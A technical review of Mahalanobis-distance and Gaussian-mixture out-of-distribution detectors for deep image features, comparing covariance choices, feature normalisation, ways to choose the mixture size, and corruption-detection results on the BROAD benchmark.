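Researchers disagree about whether to discard low-variance directions. *ReMaD* (2026) argues that the Mahalanobis distance magnifies irrelevant features and recommends keeping 99% of the variance, or 95% when many low-variance directions share the remainder. *Modeling the Distribution of Normal Data in Pre-Trained Deep Features* (Rippel, Mertens and Merhof, 2020) found that the low-variance components were the crucial ones for detecting anomalies. *Heuristic Hyperparameter Choice for Image Anomaly Detection* (2023) proposes "negated PCA", which keeps only the directions with the smallest variance, because defects in images are often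 subtle.

*Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (Kamoi and Kobayashi, 2020) computed the distance from different subsets of the 512 principal components of a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with SVHN as the OOD data. The first 9 components, which hold about 70% of the variance, gave an AUROC of 88.1%. The other 503 gave 94.1%, slightly better than the 93.9% from all 512.

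For classification the pattern was the opposite. A classifier using the first 9 components was 94.1% accurate, matching one that used all 512, while a classifier using the rest was 20.5% accurate. Kamoi and Kobayashi concluded that the Mahalanobis distance relies mostly on information that the classifier hardly uses. This would explain why a single Gaussian fitted without class labels did as well as the class-based version (93.9%), and why the distance combines well with ODIN, a detector based on softmax. In a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, ODIN alone had an AUROC of 95.5% on SVHN, a single-Gaussian detector had 97.7%, and the two together had 99.4%.

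Later networks do not all behave this way. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* repeated the exercise on large pretrained image models, adding directions starting from either the highest or the lowest variance. One vision transformer (ViT) performed best using mainly its low-variance directions. Some models nearly matched their best performance with only a few high-variance directions, and others needed most of the directions. A fixed rule such as "keep 99%" could therefore help one network and harm another. These comparisons used images with new content, so an engineer checking for corruption would need to repeat them with corrupted images.

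### Tied or separate covariances?

In 2019 Ahuja and colleagues compared three models of the features: a Gaussian mixture for each class, a single Gaussian per class with its own covariance, and a single Gaussian per class with a covariance shared across classes. They chose the number of mixture components with an information criterion that penalises complexity. The features came from a small network trained on MNIST and from a ResNet and a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10.

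The OOD inputs were images altered by FGSM, a simple adversarial attack, and images from four other datasets: Fashion-MNIST (clothing), EMNIST (handwritten letters), SVHN, and LSUN (scenes). The table gives the AUROC in percent for the mixture, separate and tied fits, in that order. Layer 0 is nearest the output, and bold marks the cases where the tied fit had the highest AUROC.

| Network and OOD inputs | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
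|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST network, Fashion-MNIST | 92.9 / 91.8 / 92.1 | 92.9 / 93.5 / 75.3 | 97.0 / 97.5 / 89.0 |
| MNIST network, EMNIST | 94.0 / 93.2 / 91.9 | 96.2 / 96.3 / 93.4 | 96.7 / 97.2 / 93.1 |
| MNIST network, FGSM | 87.2 / 85.9 / 84.4 | 88.6 / 85.7 / 66.8 | 92.0 / 92.0 / 62.6 |
| ResNet, SVHN | 94.2 / 93.1 / 90.0 | 94.3 / 94.3 / 92.3 | 94.2 / 94.3 / 92.3 |
| ResNet, LSUN | 78.2 / 80.8 / 79.8 | 75.3 / 82.9 / **84.3** | 75.7 / 82.9 / **84.3** |
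| ResNet, FGSM | 91.0 / 89.0 / 87.9 | 92.5 / 91.9 / 91.8 | 92.4 / 91.9 / 91.8 |
| DenseNet, SVHN | 76.7 / 75.2 / **77.2** | 85.2 / 84.7 / 73.3 | 78.1 / 78.1 / 51.1 |
| DenseNet, LSUN | 69.5 / 69.9 / 64.8 | 94.8 / 95.2 / **95.4** | 78.2 / 78.2 / 74.8 |
| DenseNet, FGSM | 85.7 / 86.4 / 83.6 | 92.7 / 92.5 / 90.3 | 88.0 / 88.0 / 80.5 |

The tied fit did better in 4 of the 27 comparisons, by at most 1.4 percentage points, and sometimes did far worse. At the DenseNet's layer 2, it was barely better than chance on SVHN. Separate covariances helped more at layers farther from the output, improving the AUROC by an average of 1.5 points at layer 0, 6.0 at layer 1 and 9.0 at layer 2. Ahuja and colleagues expected this, because the theoretical link between softmax and a tied covariance applies only to the final layer.

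The mixture had no clear advantage over a single Gaussian with its own covariance: each won 11 comparisons, and they tied in the other 5. For the ResNet on LSUN, the mixture was more than 7 points worse at both inner layers. Ahuja and colleagues suggest that the mixture had too many parameters to estimate reliably. At the DenseNet's layer 2, the two fits had identical results, which would happen if the criterion had chosen one component per class.

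A fit that is good for classification may be worse for detection. When Ahuja and colleagues used the densities to classify MNIST digits from layer 2, the mixture was 86.0% accurate and the tied fit 98.3%. But the mixture was much better at detecting Fashion-MNIST images from the same layer.

They also tested a video classifier against an attack that adds a four-pixel border to the frames. An attacker with full knowledge of the classifier cut its accuracy from 84.1% to 4.2%. At layer 0, the AUROC for detecting the attacked videos was 97.6% with the mixture, 99.4% with separate covariances and 83.2% with a tied covariance. Softmax confidence had an AUROC of 12.0%, because it was usually higher on the attacked videos. For a weaker attack made without that knowledge, the layer-0 figures were 86.6%, 90.8% and 83.6%, and softmax reached 72.7%.

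This is good evidence for separate covariances when there are ten classes with thousands of examples each, although none of the OOD inputs were natural corruptions. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, a tied covariance has done much better than a mixture, provided the features are normalised.

### The length of the feature vector

The norm of a feature vector is its length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. In high dimensions, the norms of Gaussian samples barely vary. For example, with 1,024 independent features of mean 0 and variance 1, the norm is about 32, with a standard deviation of 0.7. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) found that the features of many ImageNet classifiers differ greatly from this pattern, which harms detection.

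A more accurate classifier can give a worse detector, even when both detectors use the Mahalanobis distance with a tied covariance. A SwinV2 network with 87.1% accuracy on ImageNet had an FPR95 of 58.2% on NINCO, a collection of images from classes outside ImageNet. A ViT with 84.5% accuracy had an FPR95 of 31.3%.

The SwinV2 features violated both assumptions behind the method. Their norms varied far more than the fitted Gaussians predicted, both within and between classes. The norms also had heavy tails, with extreme values much too common. The classes also had unequal covariances. Müller and Hein measured the squared relative difference between each class's variance and the shared variance, averaged over all directions. It was 0.26 for SwinV2, so a class's variance typically differed from the shared one by about 50%. For the ViT it was 0.05, or about 22%.

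As a result, the distance depended strongly on the norm. Inputs with small norms had small distances whether they were clean or OOD. To test this, Müller and Hein multiplied the features of only the OOD images by a constant. Doubling the features made the detector catch every OOD image, and halving them made it miss every one. It also classified a vector of zeros as clean. A corruption that weakens a network's activations could therefore make an input look more normal.

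One remedy is to divide every feature vector by its norm, both before estimating the means and covariance and when testing an input. For SwinV2, this lowered the variance mismatch from 0.26 to 0.12 and brought the features closer to a Gaussian. It also spread false alarms more evenly over the classes. At the threshold that accepts 95% of clean images, the rejected clean images came from 634 of the 1,000 classes before normalisation and 728 after. Rejecting the same number at random would affect about 918 classes, so some unevenness remained.

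Across 44 ImageNet models and five OOD datasets, normalisation reduced the average FPR95 from 42.5% to 34.9%. Some of this reduction came from a ResNet-50 trained with a contrastive method, which went from 95.5% to 44.5%. Without that model, the average reduction would still be about 6.6 percentage points.

Normalisation made FPR95 worse for three models: an ordinary ResNet-50 (49.5% to 52.0%) and two ViTs trained with a recipe called augreg (25.7% to 28.3%, and 21.0% to 23.9%). The ViT from the puzzle was one of these two, and its norms already needed little correction. The effect depends more on training than on architecture. For a ViT with the same pretrained weights but different fine-tuning, normalisation reduced FPR95 from 54.2% to 38.2%. On CIFAR-100, normalisation helped all eight networks tested, reducing the average from 52.5% to 44.1%.

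Besides the five OOD datasets of new objects, scenes and textures, Müller and Hein tested 17 kinds of synthetic image, such as noise and plain colours. A detector failed a test if it accepted at least 10% of the images of that kind. Normalisation raised the number of models that passed all 17 tests from 4 to 19 of 39, and reduced SwinV2's failures from 10 to none. This shows that the distance without normalisation can miss obviously abnormal inputs, although these images have little in common with a slightly noisy photograph.

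Normalising the features did not make mixtures competitive. Müller and Hein fitted a Gaussian mixture to the normalised features, following Mukhoti and colleagues, and got an average FPR95 of 56.3%. The mixture did worse than the tied-covariance distance on all 44 models. A shortage of data per class is a likely cause, though perhaps not the only one, because the mixture was still 6 and 10 points worse on two of the smallest networks, which have only 192 features.

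Normalisation also has a drawback. Two feature vectors that point the same way get the same score, so the normalised score cannot detect a corruption that changes only their length. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* therefore treats normalisation as adjustable and divides each vector by its norm raised to a power β. Setting β to 0 leaves the features unchanged, and setting it to 1 normalises them fully. The best value varied widely between models and was sometimes negative, which exaggerates differences in length. Choosing β from clean data alone gave an average FPR95 of 35.3% over 12 models, compared with 36.0% for full normalisation and 37.2% for none. The benefit of normalisation was much smaller here than in the larger collection of models, so it is worth checking whether it helps on the network being used.

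Normalisation also affects how large the ridge term should be. When a vector of 1,024 features is scaled to unit norm, the average variance of the features cannot exceed 1/1,024, or about 0.001. A ridge term of 0.01 would be more than ten times that.

### Adjusting the covariance for each input

The methods so far fix the covariance before any test input arrives. In *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025) instead adjust it for each input. They argue that outliers in the training data inflate the variance in some directions, so out-of-distribution inputs in those directions seem too close to the clean data.

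Their method normalises the features and estimates a tied covariance C. It then takes the part of the test input's features that lies in the low-variance directions, v, and subtracts vvᵀ from C. Restricting the change to these directions is meant to protect the main structure of the clean data. If r is the displacement from a class mean, the squared distance becomes

rᵀ(C − vvᵀ)⁻¹r = rᵀC⁻¹r − (rᵀC⁻¹v)² / (p − 1), where p = vᵀC⁻¹v.

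Guo and colleagues attribute the benefit to greater sensitivity, because less variance along v should mean a larger distance. The formula supports this only if p is less than 1, but they found that p was far above 1 on ImageNet features, which means the adjustment makes the distance smaller. The method may instead work because, when p is large, the correction removes most of the displacement along v, so the size of the input's low-variance part matters less and its direction matters more.

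Normalisation often accounts for much of the apparently large improvement over the plain Mahalanobis distance. The table gives the FPR95 in percent, averaged over six OOD datasets.

| Training data and network | Plain distance | Normalised baseline | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | 47.6 | 18.9 | 14.6 |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | 58.1 | 35.8 | 30.0 |
| ImageNet, ViT | 27.1 | 33.2 | 26.9 |
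| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 80.6 | 60.4 | 51.8 |

For the ViT, the full method was no better than the plain distance. Nearly all of its gain over the normalised baseline came from using the within-class covariance, as Lee and colleagues did in 2018. The adjustment itself helped the ResNet-50 more, but only when Guo and colleagues restricted it to low-variance directions. Across four ImageNet networks, the average FPR95 fell from 58.4% with the plain distance to 49.7%, and the ResNet-50 accounted for 7.2 of those 8.7 points.

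On OOD images that closely resemble the training classes, the adjustment reduced the average FPR95 of the Mahalanobis distance from 73.3% to 62.5%. A search for the nearest training examples did better, at 48.0%. These tests also used images from new classes rather than corrupted images.

The extra computation adds little to the total time, most of which goes to running the network. Scoring 10,000 CIFAR-10 images took 236 seconds, compared with 222 for the plain distance. The published algorithm inverts a new matrix for every input, but the formula above gives the same distance from C⁻¹, so a single inversion is enough.

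## How many components should the mixture have?

The number of components, K, controls how much detail the density can capture. If K is too small, each component has to cover several groups of clean features and the empty space between them.

Suppose that, along a single feature, 99% of the clean data forms a cluster with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the other 1% forms a cluster with mean 10 and the same standard deviation. A single Gaussian fitted to all the data has mean 0.1 and variance 1.99. The table compares its NLL with that of the correct two-component mixture.

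| Input | One component | Two components |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (centre of the common cluster) | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| 5 (empty gap) | 7.3 | 13.4 |
| 10 (centre of the rare cluster) | 25.9 | 5.5 |

Almost no clean examples lie near 5, but an input there gets a much lower anomaly score under the single Gaussian than one at 10, which is rare but valid. Adding the second component reverses this order. The input at 10 still scores 4.6 higher than the one at 0, because its cluster has about a hundredth of the weight, but a difference this size hardly matters in high dimensions.

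With too many components, each covariance matrix is estimated from too few examples, so new clean inputs score worse than training inputs. Suppose 50,000 examples with 64 features fall into equally large Gaussian clusters, and the mixture has one full-covariance component per cluster.

| Components | Examples per component | Average excess NLL of new clean inputs over training examples |
|---|---|---|
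| 10 | 5,000 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 500 | 4.9 |
| 500 | 100 | 63 |

If the clusters were known exactly and had equal spread, the NLL of clean inputs would have a standard deviation of about 5.7. Estimation error raises the NLL of clean inputs by a negligible amount with 10 components, but by about eleven of these standard deviations with 500. Setting the threshold on held-out data accounts for this increase, but estimation error also spreads out the clean scores, which makes mild corruption harder to detect.

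### Components that collapse onto one example

In the extreme case, a component sits on a single training example. Let its mean equal that example's features, and let its standard deviation be σ in every direction. With d features, its density at the example is

(2πσ²)^(−d/2),

which grows without limit as σ shrinks. The other components keep the density above zero at every other example, so the log-likelihood of the whole training set goes to infinity. With 64 features, each tenfold cut in σ adds 64 log 10, or about 147.

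A mixture with unrestricted covariances therefore has no true maximum-likelihood fit, as *Mixture-Models* (2024) points out. *Penalized maximum likelihood for multivariate Gaussian mixture* proves the multivariate case and adds that fixing the means in advance may not help, because a covariance can still become singular. EM can reach these degenerate solutions in practice. *A data driven equivariant approach to constrained Gaussian mixture modeling* (2016) cites a result by Biernacki and Chrétien that EM moves towards a degenerate solution extremely fast once it is close to one.

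A variance floor keeps the likelihood finite by setting a minimum variance in every direction. This is the same as putting a lower bound on the smallest eigenvalue of each covariance matrix, a remedy that *Constrained Optimization for a Subset of the Gaussian Parsimonious Clustering Models* (2013) develops. With a floor of 0.000001 and 64 features, the log-density at a component's mean cannot exceed about 383. The small ridge term that scikit-learn adds by default has the same effect. A tied covariance also keeps the likelihood finite, because one component cannot shrink unless they all do.

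The variance floor keeps the likelihood finite, but a component can still increase it by collapsing onto a single example. If features have unit variance, an ordinary example has a log-density of about −91. A component that collapses onto one of 50,000 such examples raises the total log-likelihood by about 463, even after accounting for its small weight. That component is useless for scoring, since almost no new input will be close enough to get a higher density from it. These components usually have both a very small weight and a very small variance, so they are easy to find by inspecting the fit.

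*Local Diagnostics of Learned Event Representations for Anomaly Detection at the HL-LHC* (2026) turns this inspection into a rule for choosing K. The study reduces 256 features of simulated particle collisions to 64 with PCA, fits full-covariance mixtures, and requires every component to hold at least a fifth of an equal share of the events. Mixtures of up to seven components pass. The eighth component held only 1.6% of the events, below the required 2.5%, and took all of them from one existing component. The mixture sorts events into groups that physicists can interpret, while a separate network supplies the anomaly score, so the result provides little evidence about detection.

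EM's starting values also affect comparisons between mixture sizes. *Convergence and Optimality of the EM Algorithm Under Multi-Component Gaussian Mixture Models* (2025) proves that EM can converge from less accurate starting means when the components are farther apart. Large mixtures often have overlapping components, so they probably need more starts. A mixture with K + 1 components can always match the training likelihood of one with K, because one component can be split into two identical halves. If the training likelihood falls when K increases, EM has stopped too early or converged to a poor solution, and comparing the two sizes would be misleading.

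### Rules for choosing the size

The simplest rule is one component per class. It needs labels but no search for the right number, and it works well if each class forms a single cluster, but some classes form several. *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies* (Efe and Temizel, 2026) fits mixtures to the features of normal factory images. The "juice bottle" images split into four groups, one each for cherry and orange juice and two for banana. Images of cable connectors split into three groups, one per connector type, and the other three product categories each formed a single group. Efe and Temizel used the groups as training labels for a classifier and did not score inputs with the mixture.

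*Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) sets the number of clusters in each class to the square root of the number of training examples in that class. That would give 70 clusters for each CIFAR-10 class and 22 for each CIFAR-100 class. The method fits boxes around its clusters, which takes far less data than estimating covariance matrices. In a Gaussian mixture with 512 features, 70 components per CIFAR-10 class would leave about 71 images to estimate each full covariance matrix, too few to keep it from being singular.

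An engineer can choose the number of components without labels by using held-out likelihood. The engineer fits a mixture with each candidate number to one part of the clean data and keeps the number that gives the highest mean log-likelihood on the rest. Cross-validation repeats this with a different part left out each time. Efe and Temizel started with the number chosen by cross-validation, then reduced it until the clusters were well separated, reasonably large and stable under resampling. As with the examples used to set the threshold, the held-out examples should ideally not have been used to train the network.

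The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) fits each size to all the data and charges for every parameter:

BIC(K) = −2 log L + p log N.

Here L is the maximised likelihood, p is the number of free parameters and N is the number of examples. The number of components with the lowest BIC is chosen. *Dimension-Calibrated Unexplained Mass* (2026), which uses mixtures to monitor data streams, prefers BIC to the usual clustering measures because BIC evaluates the likelihood directly.

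With 64 features and full covariances, each component has 2,145 parameters: 64 for its mean, 2,080 for its covariance and one for its weight. Going from 10 to 20 components adds 21,450 parameters. With 50,000 examples, log N is 10.82, so the BIC penalty rises by about 232,000. To compensate, the total log-likelihood must rise by half of that, or about 2.32 per example, which means the density at a typical clean example must increase about tenfold.

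Choosing by held-out likelihood requires a smaller improvement in fit. In large samples, the mean log-likelihood is lower on new data than on the training data by about p/N. Twenty components should therefore have a higher held-out likelihood than ten if they raise the mean training log-likelihood by more than 21,450 / 50,000, or 0.43. The table shows the gain per example that each rule requires to go from 10 to 20 components.

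| Covariance type | Added parameters | Held-out likelihood | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spherical | 660 | 0.013 | 0.07 |
| Diagonal | 1,290 | 0.026 | 0.14 |
| Tied | 650 | 0.013 | 0.07 |
| Full | 21,450 | 0.43 | 2.32 |

To justify adding components, BIC always requires a gain in log-likelihood ½ log N times as large as held-out likelihood does, which is 5.4 times here. If full covariances raise the log-likelihood by 1 per example, held-out likelihood is best with 20 components and BIC is best with 10.

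In small problems, BIC and held-out data can favour the same number of components, K. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) fits mixtures to spectra summarised in eight dimensions. BIC is lowest at three components, and held-out spectra support that choice. BIC can also be more stable. *Towards Strong AI* (2024) drew one-dimensional data from three components and used each method to select K at different sample sizes. The selected K varied under both methods, but more under repeated 80–20 splits than under BIC.

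In high dimensions, BIC's penalty can outweigh the gain in likelihood from adding a component. With 512 features and 50,000 examples, an extra full-covariance component must raise the mean log-likelihood by 14.3 for BIC to favor it. *Uncertainty-Aware PCA for Arbitrarily Distributed Data Modeled by Gaussian Mixture Models* (2025) describes BIC as unstable in high dimensions, so it chooses K after reducing the dimension with PCA, then fits a mixture with K components to the original features. This last step is risky for a detector because a K that is reasonable in 50 dimensions may leave too little data to estimate each covariance in 500.

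How an implementation counts parameters is also worth checking. *GEM* (Wu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025; unrelated to the energy score of that name) detects unfamiliar instructions to AI agents that operate phones and computers. It reduces each input to its distance from the centre of the training data and fits a one-dimensional mixture to the distances. Its BIC formula multiplies log N by the number of components instead of the number of parameters, which in one dimension makes the penalty about a third of its usual size. In the 64-feature example, the same formula would nearly remove the penalty, lowering the required gain from 2.32 to 0.001.

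### Why the best fit may not be the best detector

All of these likelihood rules favor mixtures that assign high density where clean data lies. Detection also depends on the density the mixture assigns where corrupted inputs land, and there may be hardly any clean examples there to check it against.

Suppose the rare cluster at 10 in the first example consists of naturally blurred photographs, and a blur corruption moves the features of sharp photographs to the same place. The two-component mixture fits the clean data much better, but it lowers the score of these corrupted inputs from 25.9 to 5.5. This is reasonable if the monitor should flag only unfamiliar inputs, but a failure if it should flag blur.

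A broad component can have a similar effect. In the astronomy example, the broadest of the three components holds the spectra far from the centre. Such a component can improve the fit to unusual clean data, but it also raises the density over a wide region where corrupted inputs might fall.

One could instead choose the K that gives the best AUROC on corrupted images, but the result will be too optimistic if it is reported on the same images. Part of this bias comes from luck. If eight values of K were equally good and each measured AUROC had an independent error of about 1 percentage point, the best of them would look about 1.4 points too good on average. More test images would reduce this error, but they would not remove the bias from choosing a K that suits these corruptions and may not suit others.

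One could tune the number of components on Hendrycks and Dietterich's four extra corruption types and test on the main 15. But each extra type belongs to the same family as several test types, so a number tuned on one kind of blur may still have an advantage on the others. Testing on a family left entirely out of the tuning is stricter.

Efe and Temizel checked for this kind of leak by training two versions of their classifier, one with brightness and zoom-out changes and one without either. They tested both on clean images and on images darkened or zoomed out at random. The first version had an AUROC of 94.9% on the clean images and 94.1% on the altered ones, and the second had 93.2% and 92.5%. Both lost less than a point, so training on the test's alterations does not explain the robustness.

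A practitioner may be able to choose a detector without any anomalies. *Can We Predict kNN-Based Anomalous Sound Detection Performance from Embedding-Space Geometry?* (2026) compared 208 candidate systems for detecting abnormal sounds. Choosing by the variance of the scores on normal recordings beat a random choice by 2.4 percentage points, and choosing by performance on labelled anomalies from related objects beat it by 3.6. The best methods based on artificial anomalies did better still on the evaluation sets. These systems measured distances to nearest neighbours, so the approach still needs to be tested for choosing the number of mixture components.

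### Experiments with mixture size

Most experiments on mixture size test for new content instead of corruption, and many change more than the size. Shao, Song and Ermon (2020), in *Understanding Classifier Mistakes with Generative Models*, fitted a mixture of 1,000 components with diagonal covariance to CIFAR-100 features without using labels. Across three networks and three OOD image datasets, the mixture had a higher AUROC than Lee and colleagues' class-based Mahalanobis distance in seven of the nine cases. The difference was small on an ordinary DenseNet with SVHN as the OOD data (95.7% against 94.4%) and largest on a network trained with only 100 labels per class (72.5% against 49.5%). Besides size, the two methods differ in their use of labels and their type of covariance, so it is unclear how much the extra components helped.

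Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) report in *Hierarchical Visual Categories Modeling* that using more Gaussians per class improves detection. They trained a network on 100 ImageNet classes to produce 8,192 features that suit Gaussian models, divided these features into groups, and gave each class one Gaussian per group. The average FPR95 over four OOD datasets fell from 24.4% with 8 groups to 23.1% with 16 and 22.0% with 32.

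Each Gaussian in this mixture, however, describes a different set of features of the same image, whereas the components of an ordinary mixture describe different groups of images. Adding feature groups also makes the covariance matrices smaller. With 8 groups, each matrix covers 1,024 features, which is a lot to estimate from at most 1,300 images per class. With 32 groups, each covers only 256. The improvement may therefore come from better covariance estimates. Li and colleagues also tuned their settings according to the experimental results, so the figure for 32 groups may be optimistic.

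The most direct evidence that a single Gaussian can be too simple comes from CLIP, a network trained to give matching images and captions similar features. *The Hyperspherical Geometry of CLIP Latent Space* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares a single Gaussian with a mixture of von Mises–Fisher distributions, which are bell-shaped densities over the direction of a feature vector, ignoring its length. The single Gaussian tended to assign lower likelihoods to captions about rare concepts than to captions about common ones. Its scores separated the two groups with an AUROC of 78%, compared with 58% for the mixture. An AUROC of 50% would mean no bias.

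The mixture was also better at distinguishing COCO photographs from OOD ones. FPR95 fell from 67.8% to 48.0% on all of COCO, and from 75.1% to 33.5% on images of rare concepts. The improvement on rare concepts varied a lot between networks. On two others, FPR95 fell from 46.7% to 45.6% (BLIP-2) and from 92.1% to 80.0% (CoCa).

Some of this improvement may have other causes. The mixture uses normalised features and the single Gaussian does not, and normalisation alone often helps. Yu and colleagues also fitted the densities to the same COCO images they used as clean test data. With 500 components for about 5,000 images, or about ten per component, overfitting could make the clean test images look more normal than new ones would. They varied the number of components from 70 to 1,000, but measured only how well the components' keywords matched the captions. With ten keywords per component, this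 measure stayed between 0.670 and 0.673.

Two other studies varied the number of components more directly. *Mixture Prototype Flow Matching for Open-Set Supervised Anomaly Detection* (2026) places a mixture inside a larger generative model. On AITEX, a texture dataset, its detection score rose from 0.980 with 8 components to 0.992 with 32, then fell to 0.989 with 64. The last difference is well within the variation between runs. *LE-GDA* (2026) classifies images from a few labelled examples. With 16 examples per class and a fixed shared covariance, its accuracy fell steadily, by 2.1 percentage points in total, as the number of components per class rose from 1 to 16. At 16 components, each one represents a single image. Accuracy is a poor guide to detection, but the result shows how quickly adding components to a small dataset leaves too few examples for each.

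Another option is to keep a simple mixture and correct its shape. Lafon, Rambour and Thome (2024), in *Energy Correction Model in the Feature Space for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, start from a mixture q(z) with one component per class and a tied covariance. They multiply it by a learned factor:

p(z) ∝ q(z) exp(−E(z)).

A small neural network computes the correction, E(z). Training lowers E at clean features and raises it at artificial features sampled from the current model. The sampling starts from the mixture, so the correction mostly reshapes the density near the clean data. A penalty on large values of E keeps the correction from overriding the mixture. The final score is E(z) − log q(z), up to a constant.

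The table gives the FPR95 in percent for the mixture, the learned energy and the combination. The near OOD data was TinyImageNet and whichever of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 the network wasn't trained on. The middle group was LSUN and Places365 (both scene datasets), and the far group was textures and SVHN.

| Training data and score | Near | Middle | Far | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, mixture alone | 51.8 | 46.8 | 7.0 | 35.1 |
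| CIFAR-10, energy alone | 44.5 | 33.5 | 15.7 | 31.3 |
| CIFAR-10, combined | 47.5 | 41.0 | 8.7 | 32.4 |
| CIFAR-100, mixture alone | 84.2 | 86.2 | 28.3 | 66.2 |
| CIFAR-100, energy alone | 80.9 | 85.3 | 63.0 | 76.4 |
| CIFAR-100, combined | 82.9 | 85.2 | 27.0 | 65.0 |

The mixture detected far inputs much better than near ones. The correction improved detection of near inputs by 4.3 points on CIFAR-10 but only 1.3 on CIFAR-100. The energy alone detected near inputs better than the corrected mixture did, but on CIFAR-100 it missed most of the far inputs, which the mixture helped catch. Lafon and colleagues did not try more components per class, so a larger mixture might have provided some of the correction's improvement on near inputs.

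## How well does the score detect corrupted images?

The most detailed figures for large photographs come from BROAD, a benchmark that Guille-Escuret and colleagues released in 2023. It uses ImageNet as the clean data and covers five kinds of shift: new classes, adversarial attacks, computer-generated images, corruptions, and photographs showing objects from more than one class. The corruptions are defocus blur, Gaussian noise, snow and brightness, all at severity 5. The two classifiers are a ResNet-50, which is 74.2% accurate on clean images, and a ViT, which is 85.3% accurate.

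BROAD does not test the NLL of a mixture fitted to features. Its closest detector is the Mahalanobis distance of Lee and colleagues, which should rank images much as the mixture's NLL would because it uses one covariance matrix for all classes.

Lee and colleagues combined the distances from several layers, using weights fitted on OOD examples. Guille-Escuret and colleagues did not fit weights because a deployed system rarely has such examples in advance. They tested the distance at the first block of layers, the distance at the last layer, and the unweighted average over all layers. For the ViT they used only the class token, a vector that collects information from the image patches and is used for the final classification.

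The table gives the AUROC in percent, averaged over the four corruptions.

| Score | ResNet-50 | ViT |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance, first block | 76.5 | 31.5 |
| Mahalanobis distance, last layer | 75.2 | 83.3 |
| Mahalanobis distance, all layers | 89.4 | 95.6 |
| Softmax confidence | 86.7 | 78.6 |
| Energy | 91.1 | 83.8 |

Averaging the score over all layers did better than using the last layer alone, by 14 percentage points on the ResNet-50 and 12 on the ViT. On the ViT, the average was the best of the benchmark's 17 individual detectors, about 9 points ahead of the next. On the ResNet-50, energy did slightly better than the average and takes less compute. The last layer alone, the usual source of features, did worse than softmax confidence on the ResNet-50 and about as well as energy on the ViT. The choice of layer mattered at least as much as the choice between a distance and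 a confidence score.

### Differences between corruptions

The averages combine very different results. This table gives the classifier's accuracy and each detector's AUROC for each corruption, in percent.

| Network and measure | Defocus blur | Gaussian noise | Snow | Brightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, accuracy | 15.0 | 5.7 | 15.6 | 55.6 |
| ResNet-50, first block | 46.4 | 98.3 | 88.7 | 72.7 |
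| ResNet-50, last layer | 68.9 | 96.4 | 78.7 | 57.0 |
| ResNet-50, all layers | 92.9 | 99.5 | 91.3 | 74.0 |
| ResNet-50, softmax | 94.1 | 94.9 | 87.6 | 70.3 |
| ResNet-50, energy | 96.6 | 97.9 | 94.3 | 75.8 |
| ViT, accuracy | 42.1 | 42.9 | 56.8 | 76.1 |
| ViT, first block | 41.0 | 62.5 | 7.0 | 15.4 |
| ViT, last layer | 82.3 | 97.2 | 85.1 | 68.6 |
| ViT, all layers | 99.7 | 99.99 | 96.1 | 86.3 |
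| ViT, softmax | 88.8 | 85.7 | 77.1 | 62.8 |
| ViT, energy | 94.5 | 91.2 | 83.5 | 66.1 |

For the last-layer and all-layer distances, noise was the easiest corruption to detect and brightness the hardest, on both networks. This partly reflects how much each corruption reduced accuracy, since brightness reduced it least. But blur and noise reduced the ViT's accuracy by nearly the same amount, and its last-layer distance still had an AUROC of 82% for blur and 97% for noise. Detection also depends on the direction in which a corruption moves the features.

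At the ViT's first block, the AUROC for snow was only 7%, so the score nearly always rated snowy images as more normal than clean ones. Reversing the score would have given an AUROC of 93%, so the class token already held information about snow. However, reversing it would have made noise harder to detect, and an engineer with no corrupted examples would not know to do it.

The all-layer average detected snow well even though it included the first block. The layers whose distances vary most dominate an unweighted average, so the first block may have contributed little.

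### Unusual images and wrong answers

The results so far are for detecting every corrupted image. The table adds BROAD's second evaluation, on errors caused by corruption, and a third, in which the detector separates wrong answers from right ones on clean images alone. The figures are AUROCs in percent.

| Network and score | All corrupted images | Errors on corrupted images | Errors on clean images |
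|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, softmax | 86.7 | 95.9 | 86.3 |
| ResNet-50, Mahalanobis, all layers | 89.4 | 89.9 | 54.7 |
| ViT, softmax | 78.6 | 95.8 | 89.2 |
| ViT, Mahalanobis, all layers | 95.6 | 99.1 | 54.9 |

Softmax confidence was much better at finding errors than at finding corrupted images. The error-finding task leaves out corrupted images that the network classifies correctly, often with high confidence, and clean images that it misclassifies, often with low confidence. The Mahalanobis distance was only slightly better than chance at finding errors on clean images, which fits its use as a test for unusual features.

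An engineer who wants to catch harmful corruption would therefore choose softmax confidence for this ResNet-50 and the all-layer distance for this ViT. The ViT's AUROC for errors caused by brightness was surprisingly high at 99.7%, compared with 96.9% for snow, although brightness was much harder to detect in the first evaluation. Leaving brightness out would reduce the ViT's average only from 99.1% to 98.9%.

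### A mixture fitted to detector scores

BROAD includes a Gaussian mixture that Guille-Escuret and colleagues fitted to the outputs of other detectors rather than to raw features. They represented each image as a vector of eight scores, or five in a faster version. The faster version uses softmax confidence, the largest logit, energy, and the Mahalanobis distances at the last layer and over all layers. A density is much easier to estimate in five or eight dimensions than in thousands.

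The mixture can detect unusual combinations of scores even if each score is ordinary by itself. For example, high softmax confidence and a large Mahalanobis distance might each be common among clean images but rarely occur together.

Guille-Escuret and colleagues chose the detectors by finding pairs whose scores were highly correlated on clean data and keeping the one in each pair that better predicted the classifier's errors. They then fitted the mixture to only the correctly classified images in a held-out set of 45,000, because misclassified images can have unusual scores.

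The number of components was chosen from 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 so that the score best predicted errors on clean images. This rule needs labels but no OOD data. The table gives, in percent, the AUROC for predicting these errors and the average AUROC over the five kinds of shift.

| Components | ResNet-50, clean errors | ResNet-50, shifts | ViT, clean errors | ViT, shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.99 | 71.85 | 82.41 | 82.91 |
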